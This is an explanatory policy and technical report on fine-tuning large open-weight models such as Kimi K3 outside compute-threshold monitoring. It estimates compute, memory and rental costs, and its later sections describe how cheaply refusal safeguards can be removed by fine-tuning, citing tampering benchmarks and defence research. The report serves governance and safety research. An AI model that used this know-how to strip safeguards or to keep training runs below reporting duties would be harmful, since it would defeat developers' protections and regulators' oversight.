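# Fine-tuning very large AI models outside monitoring regimes: compute, actors and detection

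## Fine-tuning, open weights and the monitoring of training compute

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model. An insurer that wants a language model to draft letters in its own style usually fine-tunes a finished model on its own files instead of building one. Several developers now publish very large models for anyone to download, so an organisation can fine-tune one without ever dealing with its developer.

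Governments that want to know who is developing powerful AI mostly look for very large training runs, which they identify by the amount of computation used. Most fine-tuning runs use much less. Whether this leaves a serious gap in monitoring depends on what these runs cost, what they change in a model, who can carry them out and who would notice.

### How a model learns, and learns again

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which a program repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly so that the output fits the data better. Text is passed in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model or train it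 further.

Pre-training is the first stage and usually the longest. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which gives it broad knowledge. At this point it continues a passage well but follows instructions badly. Fine-tuning here means all training after that, whether it takes an afternoon or several months. Developers tend to call their own fine-tuning before a release "post-training".

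Two of the three main forms of fine-tuning are supervised training on examples and continued pre-training. In supervised training, the trainer collects prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights until the model tends to produce similar answers. An insurer with a few thousand old letters would use this method. Continued pre-training returns to next-token prediction on a new body of text, such as a country's court judgments or books in a language that the original data barely covered. It needs no example answers, but it usually needs much more text.

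In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer beforehand. For example, a program can score the model's code by running it against tests.

A trainer can fine-tune all of a model's weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which saves a lot of memory.

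### Kimi K3 and the size of downloadable models

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Open source in the usual sense requires more than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Someone who downloads such a model therefore cannot repeat its pre-training, but they don't need to in order to fine-tune it.

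Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how large these downloads have become. Moonshot opened the model to users of its own service in mid-July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 27 July. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters and claims that no earlier open model had reached it. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the files at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. But to run the model, Moonshot recommends a linked group of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run.

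K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or just under 4 per cent, to process any one token. These are called its active parameters. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, while the number of active parameters roughly determines how much arithmetic each token takes. The computation needed to train K3 on a given text is therefore much closer to that of a conventional 104-billion-parameter model than its total size suggests.

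Moonshot itself ranks K3 behind the summer's best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap is not large. Mozilla cites a measurement by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average.

Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of their say over how it is used. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes this as a loss of control. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run Moonshot's K3 without contacting the company, as the newsletter Interconnected pointed out on the day of the release. A clause in the licence, quoted by Willison, requires businesses that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. But the licence only restrains people who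 comply with it, and this clause concerns resale of the model rather than training.

Some safety measures also do not transfer with a model's weights. When the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, it warned that the protections on its own servers do not cover copies that other people host, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

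### Why regulators count computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed.

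A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. By 2024 the United States had one at 10²⁶ operations, in an executive order since revoked, and the European Union had one at 10²⁵ in its AI Act. Heim and Koessler noted that little had been written about compute thresholds, which governments had already adopted, and their paper is the early argument for them.

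Part of that case is that a regulator can impose duties before a model exists. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run from the model's design and the quantity of data, and has strong reason to, because frontier runs take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Capability tests cannot be used this early because they require a model to test.

Training compute is also easier to monitor because large training runs need many specialised chips, which many developers rent. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's data or model. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, using a rental price they admit is optimistic, so a threshold at that level would exclude universities and most start-ups.

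Monitoring training compute is of little use unless compute is related to danger. The link rests on scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Hooker, in a critique published the same year, doubted the proxy more thoroughly and warned that any fixed threshold could soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, while evaluations of those models should settle what their developers then have to do. Pistillo and colleagues largely agree.

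The case for using compute to find organisations that build large models from scratch is strong, because few other quantities are available so early and none of the obvious ones is as easy to check.

### A small run on top of a large one

Heim and Koessler list several advantages of compute, including that it is hard to game. A developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker and presumably less dangerous model. This argument assumes that the developer trains the model from scratch.

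If the developer starts from K3 instead, it can skip the expensive stage of training, because someone else has already done it and the downloaded file contains the results. An organisation that further trains another's model, called a downstream modifier, can use very little compute and still produce a model about as capable as the original, or more capable at the tasks it trained for. The modifier's own compute is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do.

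If a model took 10²⁶ operations to pre-train and a modifier adds one per cent, the modifier's run uses 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the former American one. A rule that added the two amounts together would cover almost every minor adjustment to a very large model, while one that counted each organisation's compute separately would cover almost none. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that took an intermediate approach, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuned models, but the governor vetoed it. The run in this example would have fallen below that threshold too, by a factor of thirty.

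Heim and Koessler knew about the problem but recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws behind the approach describe pre-training, and that no comparable evidence covered the later stages. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually around 1 per cent of the pre-training amount and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. And so many people fine-tune models so often that measuring every run would overwhelm developers and regulators with paperwork.

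The last of these reasons is still a good one. The second is harder to defend, because the same paper reports that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though that estimate also covers techniques other than fine-tuning. A step that uses one per cent of the training compute can therefore have a much larger effect than that figure suggests. Heim and Koessler proposed that whoever evaluates the original model should fine-tune it as part of the test, to bring out what it can do, and should test improved versions from time to time. This is sensible, but it relies on the evaluator guessing what later holders of the weights will train the model to do, and with what data.

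Their figures also date from 2024, and developers have since put more compute into the later stages of training. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of K3 made with "significantly greater computing resources during post-training", according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It has the same number of parameters as K3, 2.8 trillion in total and 104 billion active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent, and its rate of invented answers on another test fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which gives both pairs of figures, adds that nobody outside the company had yet checked them. Similarly, three extra weeks of reinforcement learning raised the coding and cyber defence scores of Mistral's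 Large 4 between the preview and the published version, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Both companies trained their own models with their own staff, data and chips, so neither case shows that an outsider could do as well. The cases do make it hard to argue that a very large model is finished when pre-training ends, or even when its developer first releases it.

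K3.1 Pro also shows that the effect of a developer's caution can depend on what later holders of the weights do. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training set, and that the published model solves 81 per cent of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. Moonshot cannot stop others from adding such data when they train the weights further.

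### Four ways to be outside monitoring

A monitoring regime here means everything through which an authority could learn of a training run: reporting laws, cloud providers' checks on their customers, and observation from outside. Much fine-tuning happens outside all of these, and most of that is ordinary and legal. Developers who want a model they can "download, modify, and run themselves" increasingly start from Chinese open weights, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro expressly allows users to modify the model and redistribute it. Developers in this position go unmonitored because they have no one to report to, not because they are hiding.

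"Unmonitored" can, however, mean several things that need different remedies. The insurer in the opening example might fine-tune K3 on its claims files using rented chips.

**Below a threshold.** The run uses too little compute to trigger any duty. The insurer's run is almost certainly in this category, along with those of nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model. An authority that wanted to hear about such runs would have to lower the threshold or count something other than compute.

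A statute may exempt military work or scientific research, whatever the size of the training run. A defence ministry or a university could then lawfully carry out a fine-tuning run above the reporting threshold without reporting it.

A company that offers nothing in countries with a reporting rule could carry out the same large run in a country without one. It could still get the weights, since public downloads cross borders freely. Governments can also withdraw reporting rules. When President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, he ended the order's requirement to notify the federal government, although the training runs had not changed.

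A run is **unlawfully unreported** when a duty to report applies and the organisation does not comply, perhaps to conceal the run, or perhaps because it miscounted its compute or misread the rule. Of the four situations, this is the only one in which failing to report breaks a reporting law, and the one for which better detection is the natural remedy. By contrast, even an inspector with perfect instruments who detected the insurer's run could not demand a report.

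## How much compute and hardware a run needs

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the length of the training text can estimate the compute of a run with one multiplication:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, takes about four, because at every layer the program calculates both how to change that layer's weights and what error to pass to the layer before it.

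The rule is approximate but accurate enough for a budget. It understates the compute needed to train on very long documents because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage.

Only the active parameters enter the formula, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts idle for each token. Memory still depends on the total parameter count, because the model may use any expert for the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the early example of Mixtral 8x7B, which holds 47 billion parameters in memory but computes with only 13 billion for each token.

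### A billion tokens and a trillion

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released before K3, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). For training on a billion tokens, which is about 750 million English words or 7,500 books of 100,000 words, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. By Heim and Koessler's figure, a single A100 could do that many operations in a week at its full rated speed.

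The Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, is a convenient unit for these estimates because many cloud companies rent it out. It is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No training run sustains that speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the rated speed, a common planning assumption, one H100 performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the billion-token run takes about 133 H100-hours.

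A rough check against a published run suggests that 40 per cent is somewhat optimistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model without experts, on 15 trillion tokens in 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to figures that Willison collected in 2024. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI accelerator.) Using the formula, that works out to an average of about 33 per cent of an H100's rated speed. A mixture-of-experts model may well do worse, because its GPUs constantly send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. At 20 per cent, the run would take twice as many hours as at 40 per cent.

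A run on a trillion tokens is large-scale continued pre-training, a thousand times larger than the billion-token run. It takes about 1.9 × 10²³ operations and 133,000 H100-hours on the same assumptions. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained K2.5's predecessor, which also has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The trillion-token run would use about 6.5 per cent of that pre-training compute, and the billion-token run less than 0.01 per cent.

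### The price of the hours

Rental prices for the same chip vary by a factor of two or more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median advertised on-demand price of an H100 at $3.92 an hour in early November 2026. Customers often pay less than advertised. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, when the advertised median was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Near the expensive end, Amazon's cloud business was charging $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to a version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) updated that month.

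The billion-token run costs about $365 at the completed-rental rate, $520 at Sarı's median and $800 at Amazon's rate. The trillion-token run costs about $365,000, $520,000 and $800,000 at the same rates. An organisation that reserved the chips in advance at the median price of $3.26 would pay roughly $435,000 for the trillion-token run.

These estimates will go out of date, and costs may rise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rental price falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But at least one large provider, Nebius, has since raised its on-demand H100 price, from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Even if prices doubled, the billion-token run would cost about a thousand dollars, which a student could afford.

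### Memory sets the size of the cluster

Full fine-tuning of K2.5 needs about 17 terabytes of memory, and a single H100 has 80 gigabytes. With enough memory, one H100 would finish the billion-token run in five and a half days.

The usual estimate for full fine-tuning is 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold a 16-bit working copy of the parameter, and two hold the latest calculated adjustment, called the gradient. Another four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small adjustments are not lost in rounding. The optimiser, which calculates how far to move each parameter, uses the remaining eight. The standard optimiser, Adam, stores two four-byte running averages for each parameter, one of the recent gradients and one of their squares.

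For K2.5 this comes to 1.04 trillion × 16 bytes, or 16.6 terabytes. Holding that much data takes 208 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 26 servers with eight GPUs each. This is a minimum for the method, since the GPUs also need room for the intermediate results of each training step.

Experts being idle for most tokens does not lower this number. A weight used for only one token in fifty still has its own gradient and running averages, so it takes up the full 16 bytes.

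The billion-token run's 133 H100-hours would take about 38 minutes on 208 GPUs. Loading a model of this size and checking the set-up could easily take longer than the training. The trillion-token run would take about 27 days on the same cluster. For short runs, the size of the cluster barely depends on the amount of computation. The insurer from the earlier example might have 3,000 old letters of 500 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens. One pass through them takes about a fifth of an H100-hour, which costs less than a dollar, but with full fine-tuning the insurer would still need all 208 GPUs at once.

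Renting 208 linked GPUs is also harder than one would expect from the hourly price. According to SemiAnalysis, providers had no H100s to offer on demand from February to April 2026. Sarı found confirmed stock for only 30 per cent of H100 listings on 5 November, though many providers did not publish their stock. Listings also give little information about how many GPUs a provider can supply together or how fast the connections between them are, and a run spread over 26 servers depends on both.

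Newer chips reduce the number of GPUs needed. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 58 of them could hold what takes 208 H100s. The B300 cluster is also cheaper, at about $540 an hour against $815, based on the on-demand medians in Sarı's index ($9.32 an hour per B300). But B300s are scarcer, with confirmed stock in only a tenth of listings.

A run can use less than 16 bytes per parameter. Storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the requirement to 12 bytes, so K2.5 would need 12.5 terabytes, or 156 H100s. The optimiser Muon, a version of which Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, saves a similar amount because it keeps one average for most weights where Adam keeps two. Some training programs also move part of this data into the host servers' ordinary memory, which frees space on the GPUs but slows the run because the data has to be moved back and forth. The figure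 of 208 H100s is best read as what a competent team would need with standard tools and without trying to save memory.

### The same sums for Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, so full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter takes 44.8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 560 H100s or 156 B300s. It has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes a little over three times as much compute as in K2.5. The table gives results for both models, calculated with the six-times rule and assuming 40 per cent of rated speed and H100 prices of $2.74 and $3.92 an hour.

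| Model and run | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on the smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, 1 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 133 | $365–520 | 38 minutes on 208 GPUs |
| K2.5, 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 133,000 | $365,000–520,000 | 27 days on 208 GPUs |
| K3, 1 billion tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 433 | $1,200–1,700 | 46 minutes on 560 GPUs |
| K3, 1 trillion tokens | 6.2 × 10²³ | 433,000 | $1.2–1.7 million | 32 days on 560 GPUs |

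Even the largest of these runs uses about a sixteenth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

K3's weights are published in a form better suited to running the model than to training it. Most are in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, which takes half a byte per weight plus a little for scaling factors, so 2.8 trillion parameters fit into 1.56 terabytes. Rounding a finished model this coarsely usually damages it, so Moonshot AI simulated the rounding during training, from the supervised stage onwards, to let the model adapt. NVIDIA (2026) lists only its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, as supported hardware for running K3. Fine-tuning the whole model would normally require expanding the weights to 16 bits first, because 4-bit numbers are too coarse to record small adjustments. Full fine-tuning needs 28 times as many H100s as holding the downloaded weights, which fit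 on 20.

### What LoRA saves and what it gives up

LoRA avoids most of this memory by leaving the original weights alone. A layer of a model is largely made up of matrices, which are rectangular grids of weights. For each matrix W that the trainer wants to change, LoRA adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed setting that controls the strength of the correction. Only A and B change during training.

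Fine-tuning K3 this way involves relatively few weights. According to Moonshot AI's model card, the main matrices in its experts should measure 3,584 by 3,072, or about 11 million weights each. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 8 × (3,584 + 3,072), or about 53,000 weights, less than 0.5% as many. If each expert has three such matrices, which is the usual design and agrees with the model's total size, the trainer adds about 13 billion weights in total. At 16 bytes each, these take up about 0.2 terabytes, compared with 44.8 terabytes for full fine-tuning.

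The original weights must still be in memory because every token passes through them, but each takes only the space of its stored value. At 16 bits, K2.5's weights take 2.1 terabytes, about the memory of 26 H100s. Because these weights no longer change, the trainer can also store them at lower precision. At 4 bits they take about half a terabyte, which needs at least seven H100s, so one or two ordinary eight-GPU servers could hold the model and the added weights. K3's published 4-bit files and a rank-8 set of added weights total just under 1.8 terabytes, which fits in the 2.3 terabytes of a single server with eight B300s. This reduces the hardware needed from 70 older servers to one newer server, though training would be slow and long documents would soon use up the remaining memory.

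LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The program doesn't calculate adjustments for the original weights, which removes about two of the six operations per parameter. It still has to run each token forward through the whole model and pass the error back. A LoRA run on a trillion tokens would therefore need at least two thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning on the same data.

Whether LoRA produces worse results than full fine-tuning depends on the task. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that it learned less from large sets of programming and mathematics data, but preserved more of the model's other abilities. In 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning, but did worse when the data exceeded the capacity of the added weights. The insurer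 with its 3,000 letters would probably do as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, while an organisation teaching a model a new language from a trillion tokens would probably get worse results with LoRA.

Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model also involves choosing where to put the added weights. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained three open models on mathematics problems and on sorting requests by intent. When they added weights only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, the models averaged 61.7 per cent on the two tasks. Adding a similar number of trainable weights to the experts instead raised the average to 68.6 per cent. It also did less harm to the models' general abilities, with a loss of 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with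 10.4 for the attention-only models.

Adding a very small number of trainable weights was enough. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues applied LoRA directly to the matrices inside each expert, and a rank of 1 gave an average of 68.5 per cent. Doubling the rank roughly doubled the number of trainable weights but gained only 0.6 points. Training only part of the last layer worked badly, giving 39.4 per cent.

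Three limitations call for caution in applying these results to K2.5 or K3. The main comparison leaves out full fine-tuning, so it ranks the less hardware-intensive methods against each other but doesn't show what they lose relative to full fine-tuning. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth of K2.5's total, and both tasks were narrow. The results make it likely that a modest adjustment to a very large model needs only a few servers, but they don't show that LoRA can replace a long, ambitious run.

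### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In supervised training the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write it first.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a first experimental version, R1-Zero, trained directly from the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3 Base without worked examples. For each question, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model wrote several separate attempts. A program scored them by fixed rules for a correct final answer and the required format, and the training procedure compared each attempt's score with the scores of the others for that question.

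In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes only a forward pass, which uses two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on the attempt takes the usual six, so reinforcement learning needs only a third more arithmetic than supervised training on the same number of tokens. But generation is much slower than the operation count suggests. A model can process many tokens of a finished text at once, but it generates new text one token at a time, and the GPUs have to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Generating many attempts in parallel helps, but in a mixture-of-experts model the attempts use different experts, so the GPUs still have to fetch a large part of the model.

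Suppose a trainer has K2.5 make 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, with an average length of 10,000 tokens, for a total of 1.6 billion tokens. Training on these tokens takes about 213 H100-hours at 40 per cent of the GPUs' rated speed. Generating them takes another 570 H100-hours if the GPUs reach only 5 per cent, an assumed figure that varies a great deal between systems. The whole run takes close to 800 H100-hours, almost three quarters of them for generating the attempts, and costs about $3,100 at the median price.

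The trainer also gets less information for the money. A supervised run on 1.6 billion tokens supplies a correct next token at every position, while this run supplies 160,000 scores, one per attempt. A score does not show which step in a long solution went wrong. If the model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, or solves it every time, the scores in the group are identical, so comparing them provides no training signal and the attempts are wasted.

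The compute needed per attempt can also rise as the training succeeds. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try alternatives, though Guo and colleagues did nothing to require this. A trainer who extrapolates from the compute used in the first hundred steps may therefore badly underestimate what the rest of the run needs.

Tasks outside mathematics need still more equipment. To score an attempt at a programming task, the trainer must give the model a working computer environment with the right files and then run tests on the result. Cursor trained its Composer 2 coding model from K2.5 using four separate services, which handled training, generating attempts, running the coding environments and evaluation. The environments ran on ordinary processors.

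### What developers say they spent

DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning and related steps at $294,000, a figure widely reported in September 2025. That excludes about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The $294,000 reported for training DeepSeek's R1 covers more than the R1 run itself. R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is about 41,000 GPU-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The rest of the money went mostly on R1-Zero, which ran for 198 hours on the same number of GPUs, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, according to *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover*. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K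 to Train, Hits Nature Cover* adds 5,000 GPU-hours for producing training examples.

Neither of those last two pages is a strong source, and BestHub gives the number of GPUs as 648, probably a misreading of 64 × 8, which is 512. With 512 GPUs, however, the figures are consistent. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 41,000 and the examples 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is just under $295,000. More than two thirds of the published cost of R1 was therefore spent on R1-Zero, an earlier model.

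DeepSeek's total of about 147,000 GPU-hours is roughly 5 per cent of the 2.788 million that Willison reported for its base model. It is slightly more than the trillion-token run on K2.5 used, although the reinforcement learning certainly involved far fewer tokens. At the median price of late 2026, the same hours would cost about $580,000, because $2 an hour was a low price even for its time.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, reported a similar cost in 2025 for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, its 456-billion-parameter model. The run took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost $534,700 to rent, again about $2 per GPU-hour.

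There are only two figures, both from 2025 and both from developers with an interest in appearing efficient, so they are a weak basis for generalising. A year later, Moonshot AI trained nine separate models by reinforcement learning for K3, each for a different combination of subject and level of effort, and then used all nine as teachers for the final model. A single published run is therefore a poor guide to what a leading developer now spends on post-training, but it still fairly indicates what an organisation could buy for half a million dollars.

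### What the sums leave out

All these estimates cover one successful run by people who already know which settings work, but few projects are like that. When Li and colleagues wanted a reliable result for one configuration, they trained the model three times at each learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) they were considering. With four candidate rates, that would be twelve runs for one usable comparison. A trainer can do much of this searching on a smaller model, as DeepSeek did on A100s to prepare its R1 experiments. The published cost of $294,000 cannot include that work, because H800 hours account for the entire amount.

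Runs also fail for reasons that small trials don't reveal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how a faster but less exact division method in 4-bit training made the run break down after roughly a hundred steps. Hardware breaks too, so Cursor kept spare servers running to replace faulty ones. A team that expects to discard half its GPU-hours would need to double its rental estimate, and a first attempt at reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model could easily waste more than half.

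Data can cost almost nothing or more than everything else. Public text is free to download but takes work to clean, and an organisation's own files may be ready to use. Reinforcement learning requires assembling thousands of problems whose answers a program can check. If no program can check the answers, experts have to write or grade them at professional rates. If a specialist spends an hour on each of 5,000 examples at $100 an hour, the examples cost $500,000, about as much as the GPU time for a trillion tokens.

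The trainer also has to check whether the run worked by having the model answer long sets of test questions at several points during training and again at the end. The model writes these answers one token at a time, the same slow process that makes reinforcement learning use so much compute.

Staff may well be the largest cost. Splitting a trillion-parameter model across 26 servers, keeping them all busy and recognising when the training has gone wrong takes engineers with experience that few organisations have. Five such engineers would cost $750,000 for six months, assuming $300,000 a year each including overheads. That is more than the trillion-token run on K2.5 costs at the median rental price, and about 1,400 times the price of the billion-token run.

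## What fine-tuning changes in a very large model

A billion tokens of training on a trillion-parameter model costs a few hundred dollars in GPU time. Most runs of that size matter only to the organisation that pays for them. For example, an insurer's fine-tuned model writes better letters and otherwise behaves much as before. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so that it helps with requests its developer trained it to decline, or give it new abilities.

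These effects are easy to confuse because both raise a model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026) distinguishes them. A model's capability limits how much it could help an attacker, and its guardrails determine how much of that help a user gets. Guardrails can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. In the pilot run of a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, almost a third of models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing an attack.

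### Removing refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has acquired most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If refusals are mostly part of this wrapper, a short fine-tuning run can remove them, because it doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

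Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested this on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. They tried nine forms of tampering on each model, with 40 combinations of settings for each form. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The team counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, some models appeared very harmful but had probably lost too much ability to be of practical use. Among the results counted, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering.

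The largest model in these tests had 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of K3's total. Evidence on much larger models is thinner but points the same way. Researchers from Brown University, Imperial College London and several other institutions ran an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. One tester cut the model's refusals from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and the model kept its core abilities. This took about ten hours of work and less than $500 of compute, roughly the price of a billion-token run. The result comes from one tester's work on one model.

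Removing an open-weight model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers and hobbyists have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated.

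Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest models are partly an exception because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. The K2.5 result weakens the claim about fine-tuning. The claim about serving holds up better, since a modified K3 needs as much hardware to run as the original. But Tse and colleagues also note that one person can publish a modified copy for everyone else, so the number of people able to fine-tune these models may not matter much.

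Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove refusals by accident, even when the dataset is common and harmless. The insurer could train its model only on letters about storm damage and end up with one that refuses less often. It might never find out, because it has no reason to test for this.

### Hardening a model against later training

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, but most look much better in the papers that introduce them than in other teams' tests. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after a batch of examples. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gave a still lower figure, fewer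 than 100 examples. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Several hundred steps of fine-tuning take very little compute. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 500 steps process about 16 million tokens. Fine-tuning K2.5 on that many tokens costs less than $10 in GPU time at the median price.

Filtering the pre-training data is a more promising defence, because fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge that a model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents about dual-use biology, research that could serve both medicine and weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless.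 The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The full filtering procedure used less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The team then attacked its models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the leading post-training defences, but it did not restore the removed biology knowledge in the filtered models.

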